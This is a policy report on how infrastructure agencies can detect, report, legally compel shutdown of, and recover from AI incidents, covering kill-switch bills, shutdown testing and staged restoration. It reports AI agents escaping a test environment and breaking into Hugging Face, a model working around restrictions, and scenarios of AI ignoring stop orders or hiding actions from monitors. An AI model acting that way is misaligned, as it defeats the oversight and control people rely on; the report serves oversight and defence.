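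The law may not cover an incident caused only by a fault. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date and quotes a definition under which an incident must endanger an information system "without lawful authority". An attack using a stolen password clearly meets this test. An outage caused by a router that a contractor installed with the agency's permission probably doesn't, even if it grounds the country's aircraft. An AI acting through its own account is harder to classify. It has authority to send a traffic signal a bad green time if it stays within its permissions, but arguably not to use a password that it found on the same server. Lawyers could dispute this for months, so the agency should report within 72 hours and say that the cause is unknown.

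China's rules avoid this difficulty because their definition of a cybersecurity incident includes defects and breakdowns in hardware and software. They also set by far the shortest deadline in the table, one hour. In that time an operator can report little more than that something has failed, which may be all the authorities need at first. But the people who understand the system may spend that hour writing to officials instead of dealing with the failure.

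The agency depends on its AI supplier to recognise that an incident has happened. Zhang and colleagues note that SB 53 gives developers only 24 hours to report an incident when lives are at imminent risk. A government office in California could therefore learn about a dangerous model before an emergency service that uses it. The agency's contract should require the supplier to tell the agency no later than it tells any government.

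None of these deadlines is short enough to protect drivers at the motorway exit ramp, where staff have six minutes to act. The shared inference service would give 40,000 answers in the hour that China allows. The agency therefore has to rely on its own escalation ladder to respond in time.

### When does an AI incident become an emergency?

There is no agreement on who should be told or who should take charge when operators lose control of an AI. Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND, found that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for starting an emergency response and don't share a consistent approach to escalation. The researchers recommend that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and practise them, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. They also want protected channels for AI company employees to report concerns.

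Without a reporting threshold, a company decides when to tell the government about a problem. A case involving OpenAI and an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, shows how long this can take. The portal was accessed in June 2026, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the government was not told until September 10, at least ten days after OpenAI found out.

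Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes legally requiring developers of the most capable AI systems to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and require companies to improve their safeguards. Ortega models these powers on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where accidents can also kill thousands.

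The proposal includes a new test for what counts as an incident. Before releasing a system, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". If a supplier claims that its model can't send commands to outside computers, and staff at the inference service find it doing so, that would be reportable even if it did no damage. The test therefore covers near misses, which a threshold based on deaths or financial losses would leave out.

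In the Medicare case, a 24-hour deadline would have brought the news forward by at least nine days, provided the event met the test. It wouldn't have shortened the time between June and August, because the deadline runs only from discovery. The proposal also covers only systems available to the public. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a controlled test, so the proposal might not have covered them. Ortega suggests that developers could in principle write the same kind of case for systems they use internally, and the events of 2026 make that extension look necessary.

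Another weakness for public agencies is that the duty to report falls on the developer, even though the agency's staff may be the first to see a model misbehave. Ortega acknowledges that customers may also need a way to report incidents. Without waiting for a law, an agency can send the same notice to the supplier and the national cyber agency at the same time.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, proposes that governments define in advance the triggers that would automatically activate emergency powers, including temporary limits on an AI's operation. It wants courts and the public to be able to scrutinise how these powers are used. It would also give government AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, since they already test models and have working relationships with the leading companies. Automatic activation would save time, but a badly chosen trigger could impose restrictions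 during an ordinary software fault or fail to impose them in an emergency nobody foresaw.

An infrastructure agency can use a narrower trigger that doesn't require it to know what the AI intended. It could treat an incident as a possible AI emergency if staff confirm that a stop order failed, or if the AI regains access by a route that nobody built for it. In the signal region, a controller that automatically switches to its backup line wouldn't count, but new timings sent through an engineer's account after staff have cancelled the AI's own credentials would. An intruder might have sent the timings instead, but the supplier and the national cyber agency need to know in either case.

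### What to tell the public before the cause is known

People need instructions long before they need an explanation. The first statement from the signal region could be ready in advance, with only the details to fill in:

> "At 08:00 we lost remote control of some traffic signals. Most are running on stored timings. If a signal is dark or flashing red, stop and take turns. Please delay journeys you don't need to make. We don't yet know the cause. We will report again at 09:00."

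The agency needs a different public message for the inference service, which helps rank emergency calls. Few callers know that an AI does this, and a statement about an "AI failure" might make them doubt that anyone will answer. The agency should first tell people to keep calling the emergency number, then explain that call-takers are ranking calls themselves and that some calls may take longer to answer.

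The 09:00 report should appear on time even if there is no news. If it doesn't, people will look for information elsewhere, and some of what they find will be wrong. Every statement should also include the time it was true. Early reports are often wrong about the scale of a failure, as the transportation secretary's first post about the FAA's ground stop was. A statement that begins "As of 16:10, reports suggest" is easier to correct.

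Officials should be especially careful with the phrase "no evidence of an attack", which is true in the first ten minutes of almost any incident because nobody has looked yet. The agency could instead say that security staff are checking the logs and haven't finished. If it has switched off the AI, it should say so and explain that this is a precaution. Calling the AI "rogue" would suggest a cause that nobody has established. If the agency rules out the AI's conduct as a cause too early, it might have to retract the statement.

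CISA's draft plan advises federal agencies, other governments and affected companies to align their public messages when a significant incident requires them. This helps when they explain the cause of the incident, where contradictory statements do the most harm. But the agency should be free to publish safety instructions on its own, because delaying them while several press offices agree on the wording would be dangerous.

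The agency also needs other ways to deliver the statement, because its website may depend on the failed system and a power cut may take down mobile networks, as happened in San Francisco. It can use local radio, police loudspeakers and roadside signs on a separate network. An outage can also lead to fraud. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews that during a banking outage scammers would call people pretending to be from their bank. If the inference service checks benefit payments, the first statement should add that no official will telephone to ask for a password or bank details.

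## Legal powers to make a private company shut a system down

An agency may own the roads and the signal cabinets while one company supplies the AI model and another rents out the servers it runs on. If those companies are slow to stop the system, or refuse, the agency needs a legal way to make them. A contract or some existing laws may provide one. In 2026 legislators in the United States and Britain also proposed new powers.

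The agency will rarely need legal powers to protect its own equipment. Staff in the signal region can block commands at the cabinets no matter where the AI runs, and the shared inference service can disconnect a supplier's model from its clients. Legal powers matter more when an AI is also harming other organisations, or when the AI in the agency's network belongs to somebody else. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off.

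### What a contract can do

A contract is the quickest route because both sides agree on the terms before anything fails. The contract for the inference service might read: "When the duty officer calls, the supplier stops the agency's copy of the model within five minutes, without asking for a reason, and confirms by telephone." The agency often has no contract with the cloud company, so the supplier has to write the same duty into its own agreement with that company.

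A shutdown clause in the agency's contract with the supplier covers only the agency's own use of the model, so the supplier could keep serving the same faulty model to other customers, such as a hospital. If the supplier ignores the clause, the agency's legal remedies would come too late to help during the incident, because a court injunction might take days and a claim for damages could take years.

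### Existing laws, written for other emergencies

Ted Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the US Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their advanced hacking abilities. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, was promoting a new law, so he had a reason to stress the awkwardness. Export law controls what foreign countries and people can obtain, so it gives officials no obvious power to act when an American road agency's AI ignores commands.

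Other powers apply to a product's users instead of its maker. In December 2020, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect SolarWinds Orion, a network-management product, after attackers corrupted its updates. CISA could also order those agencies to disconnect an AI service, but the order wouldn't bind a city or the supplier.

Sector laws can be narrow too. One US law lets the energy secretary order emergency measures to protect the grid once the president has declared a grid security emergency. The legal definition covers cyberattacks, physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms, so an ordinary software fault doesn't qualify. An older power needs no presidential declaration, but it is for ordering companies to generate or deliver electricity, not to switch off an AI. Britain's broader Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations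 when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting transport or energy, even without an attacker. Ministers must show that the need is urgent and that they can't safely rely on existing law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working way to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order them to use it.

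The bill covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a larger system that contains one.
- It offers the technology to others, for example as an online service.
- It earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

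Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Because the definition depends on the price of computing power, a model that took $150 million of computing power to train would drop to $75 million and fall outside the definition if cloud prices halved, even though it would be no safer. CISA could correct this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do every year.

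A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

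- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The AI does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The AI hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by acting against instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure.

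Only the second requires any damage, so the Secretary could respond to a near miss. But the incident must already have happened, so evidence that a model is about to cause one isn't enough.

Before deciding, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating records, tell users how the order affects them where feasible, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means.

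A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The larger fine would ruin a company earning $500 million a year from its technology, or about $1.4 million a day. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day and could treat the fine as a business expense. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to intervene, which is a stronger threat to a company of that size.

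Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion and the export-law episode, but it may not cover either one. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they escaped, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion applies, while the government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. In the export-law episode, the concern was what Anthropic's models could do. A powerful hacking model that obeys its operators and hasn't caused serious damage doesn't meet any of the bill's four triggers.

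### Would the Act cover the two invented systems?

The signal AI would almost certainly fall outside the bill, because a model that only sets green times costs far less than $100 million to train and the road agency earns nothing from it. The Secretary therefore couldn't use the bill to order a stop, even if the AI ignored every command for a week.

For the inference service, the answer depends on who runs the model:

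| Arrangement | Would the bill reach it? | Who can stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A large AI company hosts its own model for the agency | Yes, if the company meets the cost and revenue tests | The company |
| The agency runs a copy on its own servers | Probably not, because the agency lacks the revenue | The agency |
| The agency runs a copy on rented servers | Doubtful, because rent for servers may not count as revenue from the model | The agency or the cloud company |
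| A small company hosts a cheaper model | No | The company |

Suppose a large company hosts the model and the model starts putting the wrong emergency callers first. If it keeps ranking calls after staff have told it to stop, the example about critical infrastructure seems to apply, and the Secretary can act before anyone dies. If a corrupted database is causing the bad rankings, it is much less clear that the AI is pursuing a goal of its own. The Secretary might then have to show that ten people had died because of it, which could take investigators weeks.

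In either case, the duty officer should disconnect the model long before an order arrives. The bill gives an affected agency no formal right to request an order, but calling CISA early would still help, because CISA would advise on the decision and could see whether other customers had the same problem.

### Two other bills, and the end of this Congress

A bill by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would let companies decide when to shut their systems down. The AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by its developer. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

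A company can act faster than a government department because it knows its own system and doesn't have to consult anyone. But it loses money every hour the model is off, and it may not want to admit that anything is wrong. If the company hesitated, Kennedy's approach would not help the agency.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those that a developer uses only internally. The Secretary could act before any harm occurred, but only against an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the bill, such as an autonomous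 cyberattack or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

These thresholds would exclude many infrastructure failures. Traffic delays costing $50 million an hour would not count, however long they lasted, because lost time isn't property. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on very large ones. For example, a developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt.

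The two House bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to that procedure, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. If Congress passed both unchanged, a company could argue in court that an order from Homeland Security was unenforceable. Commerce might also be unable to use export law again on the same grounds.

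The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws on AI developers, but states could still set rules for the AI that their own governments buy and use. A state could therefore require every company that supplies AI to its road agencies to accept a shutdown clause.

None of these bills is likely to become law soon. The FRONTIER Act was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of the pending AI bills to move. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* noted that the House had only one week left in session before its election break.

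The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. A member of the new Congress can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and committees have to start over. An agency writing its plan for 2027 should assume it has no federal shutdown law to rely on.

### Britain's proposed power over data centres

In the UK, Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 other MPs proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure.

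The test applies "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so the minister wouldn't have to decide whether the AI or a person using it was to blame. The amendment sets no minimum training cost or company revenue. It could cover the inference service, and even the signal AI if it ran in a regulated data centre and its failure caused enough disruption.

It is also the most practical of the proposals. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, keep a secure communication channel to the minister, and hold regular drills. They couldn't reopen after a shutdown until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

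The House of Commons hadn't considered the amendment by June 3, 2026. It debated the bill's remaining stages on June 16, and Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The government has moved more cautiously. On October 12 it promised to explore stronger protections against AI risks in the bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's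 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what appears to be the same clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, which is still far short of a power to shut down a company's model.

Another part of the bill might be more useful in an emergency. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) said it would give a minister "far-reaching powers" to direct regulated organisations for reasons of national security. These powers might allow a shutdown order after a foreign attack, but they would be harder to use for a software fault that left 2,000 junctions flashing red.

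### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules against companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum daily fine for defying an order.

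The Commission's power resembles a product recall more than an emergency stop. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company first, and the law does not require a shutdown within a set number of hours. It could keep a dangerous model off the market for months, which might protect another agency that was planning to buy it. An agency that builds its own service on a company's model may be able to file a complaint.

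These powers don't apply to the signal AI because it isn't a general-purpose model. It would more likely come under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed.

### Is a kill-switch law too broad?

When Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks and possible safeguards first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Kennedy has called the bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

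The cost and revenue thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act address much of Paul's objection. A doctor who used a prescription checker wouldn't have to build anything, but the checker could stop working if it relied on a covered model.

A bigger problem is that its triggers are too broad. AI models often misunderstand instructions, and in a "high-stakes context" some of those mistakes could arguably count as pursuing an unintended goal. Companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days, so CISA could receive thousands of trivial reports. A narrower trigger would apply only if the system kept acting after a confirmed stop order or got around a restriction. That would still cover the failures that matter most to an infrastructure agency.

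### Harm to the services that depend on the model

A shutdown order could cause an emergency. If the supplier of the inference service had to stop its model immediately, capacity would fall from 40,000 to 6,000 requests an hour, and call-takers might have no warning.

The AI Kill Switch Act only partly addresses the danger that a shutdown would disrupt essential services. CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules on what companies must be able to do, and an order would have to be proportionate. But the company would have to notify users only after it received the order. A better law would require officials to warn emergency services before issuing the order, unless even a short delay would be more dangerous.

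A more useful feature of the FRONTIER Act is that an order can apply to particular users, purposes or safeguards. The Secretary could ban a model from acting on its own but let it keep suggesting rankings to call-takers. To benefit from such an exception, the agency has to make sure that CISA and the agency's supplier know in advance that emergency calls depend on the model.

A foreign government may also give the order, so a British agency that uses an American model could lose it because of a decision in Washington. In June, the House of Commons voted 255 to 77 against requiring a national strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Until governments agree on how to warn each other, the agency's best protection is a tested fallback that doesn't depend on the same country's suppliers.

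### Could a government misuse the power?

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company that had criticised it, or to help a competitor. The proposals offer different safeguards:

| Proposal | When the restriction ends | Review by a court | Report to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No fixed date | The company can petition a federal appeals court within 60 days | Required, with no deadline |
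| FRONTIER Act | A provisional order lasts at most 45 days; a final order lasts 90 days and is renewable | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | Within 3 days |
| UK amendment NC12 | After the data centre reports on the incident and takes preventive measures | The High Court can cancel enforcement measures and order compensation | Within 7 days |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company also has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. These rules make sense in an emergency, since a company could otherwise keep a dangerous system running by filing a request. The order's lack of an end date is harder to defend, because an expiry date wouldn't delay a shutdown and would force officials to justify keeping the system off.

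Orders under the FRONTIER Act expire, but a company could spend up to 45 days under a provisional order before a court could hear an ordinary challenge. The department that issued the order would hold the only earlier hearing. A sensible law would combine the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates with the AI Kill Switch Act's early access to a court.

### Models that anyone can download

A government order can make a developer stop its own service, but it can't stop copies of the model that people have already downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act tells CISA to consider how companies release their models when the agency updates the definitions, but the Act provides no way to stop downloaded copies.

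The FRONTIER Act goes further by covering modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But its orders bind only the developer, connected companies, and people who knowingly act together with them, so they would not apply to a criminal group running its own copy. The British amendment could cover a copy in a British data centre, whoever made it, but not one abroad.

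An agency can control its own system more easily if the system uses a downloadable model. If the inference service runs the model on its own machines, the duty officer can switch it off without relying on a contract, a court order or a minister's approval, and no supplier can withdraw it without warning. But the agency has no supplier to call when the model goes wrong, so it has to employ people who understand it.

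## Restoring service and handing control back

Once staff have stopped the AI and put a fallback in place, everyone affected will want the normal service back. But restarting too soon can cause a second failure that lasts longer than the first.

### The order of work

Engineers should begin by copying the logs, the exact version of the model, its settings and any notes it stores between tasks. OpenAI recommends write-once storage for the records of agents in training, so that nobody can edit them later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The model matters as much as the logs, because without a copy, nobody can rerun it to find out why it failed once the supplier has replaced it with a corrected version.

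They then remove the cause, because a threat that is still present will return when the restrictions end. A repair has no effect until it is installed on the machines in use. The developers of Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, corrected an error in its source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security flaw. But they didn't release a new version at the time, so systems that used Brotli remained open to attack, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

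Engineers should next rebuild the servers from a copy made before the earliest sign of a problem. After an attack, last night's backup may be useless because the intruder may have been inside for months. Engineers should check the copy against a digital fingerprint recorded when the copy was made, and replace every password. If the AI's own conduct caused the problem, an older version may have the same tendency, so engineers can't assume that any copy is safe.

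Before the rebuilt AI receives live data, staff test whether they can stop it. They start it on a server with no connection to the street, order it to stop, and check the electricity meter to confirm that it has. OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before it resumed training in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI's "Control Room" can now halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own switch. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own. An agency should time how long its own AI takes to stop, and repeat the test whenever the AI gains a new connection.

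### When somebody has to visit every machine

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash each time they started. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again before they could download the correction. A technician had to start each of these in a special mode and delete a file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, the technician also needed its recovery key.

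Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. Six days later, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97 percent of its Windows installations were back online. Delta Air Lines said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. At 15 minutes per server, that would take 100 technicians 100 hours each. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and told investors that the failure had cost it $380 million in revenue and $170 million in extra expenses. CrowdStrike disputed its responsibility for how long Delta's disruption lasted.

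CrowdStrike promised afterwards to release such updates in stages. The signal region should do the same with repairs to its controllers. Forty crews would need 25 hours to fix a bad repair sent to all 2,000 cabinets, but only half an hour if it had been sent to 20.

### How Amazon's recovery caused more failures

Even without visits, a restart can overload the system that manages it. This happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, on October 19 and 20, 2025. The most detailed account is AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

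DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Automation kept its DNS records up to date so that other computers could find it. One program wrote plans for these records, and three copies of another program applied them. Each copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but only once, before it started applying the plan.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, one copy was running unusually late. Its check was out of date, so it overwrote a new plan with an old one. Another copy, which had just applied the newest plan, was deleting outdated plans and deleted the one the late copy had just put into force. This left DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia pointing to no servers. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented all three copies from applying any further plan, so engineers had to repair the damage by hand.

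They identified the source within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 2:40, but a second problem had already begun in EC2, the service that rents out computers.

EC2 manages its physical servers through temporary registrations called leases, which it has to renew every few minutes. Renewals need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two hours while it was down. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m., after trying other remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected management machines to clear their queues. EC2 had all its leases back by 5:28 a.m.

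A backlog of network settings followed, so new computers started without working connections. Automatic health checks also repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back, and engineers switched off part of that automation at 9:36 a.m. The event ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the end of the database failure, which had lasted just under three hours. AWS needed until the next morning to restore some customers' data warehouses.

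The signal region could have a small version of this problem. Suppose its server can register ten controllers a second, and a controller's attempt times out after 60 seconds and it retries. If all 2,000 reconnect at once and the server divides its time equally among them, each registration takes 200 seconds, so none succeeds. If staff reconnect them in groups of 500, each group takes 50 seconds and the whole region is back in 200 seconds.

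AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw and add protections. It also said it would build tests for its EC2 recovery process. An agency can copy both measures. The tests are useful because a recovery procedure that nobody has tried at full scale may fail when everything reconnects.

### Returning authority in stages

A working server isn't a reason to give the AI its full authority back. In the signal region, the return could follow this invented plan:

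| Stage | What the AI does | Condition for moving up | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | Calculates timings that nobody uses | Two days with no timing outside the cabinets' limits | It tries to contact a machine that isn't on its list |
| Advises | Proposes timings, which engineers may apply | Three days in which engineers catch every bad timing that supervisors plant | A planted timing gets through, or engineers reject more than 1 in 100 of the real ones |
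| Controls a few sites | Sets the timings at 20 quiet junctions, then at 200 | One week at each size, with a successful stop test every day | A readback fails, or a stop takes more than three minutes |
| Controls all | Sets the timings at all 2,000 junctions | None | Any of the conditions above |

The duty engineer can move the AI back alone, but the head of operations and an engineer who didn't work on the repair must both sign before it moves up.

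A trial at a few junctions can produce no dangerous timings even if the AI would produce many across the region. In a week, 20 junctions receive 40,320 timings. If none of them is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 13,000, at 95 percent confidence. The whole region receives 576,000 timings a day, so that rate would produce about 43 dangerous ones daily. A clean week at 200 junctions would lower that figure to about four. Both estimates assume that errors are independent and that the AI behaves the same way at busy junctions as at quiet ones. The limits in the cabinets therefore have to stay in place after the AI controls every site.

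OpenAI also restored its systems gradually after the Hugging Face intrusion. It first let its models run code by a more limited route, then assessed individual workloads before they resumed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Pausing when uncertain is a good rule for an agency too, though the motorway exit ramp needs a far shorter time limit.

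The plan takes 19 days, so if running without the AI costs $2 million an hour in delays, the total is more than $900 million. The agency can reduce this cost without giving the AI more authority by having engineers check its proposed timings and load them into the cabinets as new fixed plans. If this recovers most of the benefit, the AI may never need to do more than advise. After an ordinary fault that engineers have found and fixed, they could shorten the trials and complete all the stages in an afternoon.

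At the shared inference service, emergency-call triage should return last, because wrong answers there do the most harm.

### Clearing the backlog

When the inference service returns, it also has to deal with the requests that went unanswered. During a five-hour outage, it receives 40,000 requests an hour and handles 6,000:

(40,000 − 6,000) × 5 = 170,000 requests waiting

If the restored service can answer 50,000 requests an hour, it has capacity for 10,000 an hour beyond new requests, so the backlog takes 17 hours to clear. With spare capacity of 5,000 an hour, clearing it takes 34 hours. If the service is only partly restored and handles 25,000 requests an hour, the backlog still grows by 15,000 an hour.

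New safeguards also use capacity. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI estimated its expanded monitoring added 20 percent to the computing needed for the work being monitored. If the inference service added a similar monitor without buying more machines, its capacity would fall from 50,000 to about 41,700 requests an hour. Clearing the backlog would then take 102 hours, so the agency should consider renting extra machines before it restarts the service.

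The order in which the service works through the queue also affects how long people wait. If the service ranked requests during the outage, it answered all the emergency and safety requests, and the queue consists of 20,000 benefit checks and 150,000 letters, summaries and general enquiries. Taking the benefit checks first clears them in two hours, whereas the last of them might wait 17 hours if the service handles requests in order of arrival. AWS made a similar choice during its recovery when it delayed background jobs in one service to prioritise requests that needed an immediate response.

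Client agencies should also withdraw requests they no longer need. If staff have already written half the letters themselves, the backlog falls to 95,000 and takes nine and a half hours to clear.

The service may have to redo some of the AI's work. If the AI gave unreliable answers for an hour before anyone noticed, the service must recheck 40,000 answers, which takes another four hours of spare capacity. Staff should start with answers that could still hurt someone, such as one that dismissed a report of unsafe water.

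### Reconnecting an AI whose own conduct was the cause

An AI that has acted against its instructions is harder to clear for service than a replacement cable, because the AI may behave well in the test and badly later. No infrastructure agency has publicly had to decide whether to return such an AI to service, but OpenAI has had to decide this about its own models.

OpenAI paused limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks after finding that it sometimes worked around restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company turned the incidents into tests, trained the model to behave better and added a monitor that can pause a session. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be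 of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

OpenAI notes that a model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. If an AI misbehaves in 1 run out of 50, there is a 55 percent chance that 30 reruns will show no misbehaviour. An agency would need 149 reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, the day it concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. The intrusion began in a test of hacking skills, so it doesn't contradict the account, but good results in one setting did not prevent the intrusion in another.

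OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face intrusion too. Its expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had improved the monitoring after that incident, so the replay was an easy test. The September escape was a fairer test because it was new, and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes.

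After the September escape, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but on October 22, three weeks after the restart, the evaluators said they hadn't verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported. A public agency should have an independent party check the repairs before returning the AI to service.

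### Do safety cases carry over to infrastructure?

During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal because it doubts that they can easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

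OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs would suit an agency well. The Chinese journalist 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another team member writes a dissent looking for flaws in the safety argument, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the argument, the company starts a plan to pause all the training it affects. But OpenAI's senior reviewers work for a company that falls behind its competitors during a pause. In the signal region, the ambulance service could hold a veto.

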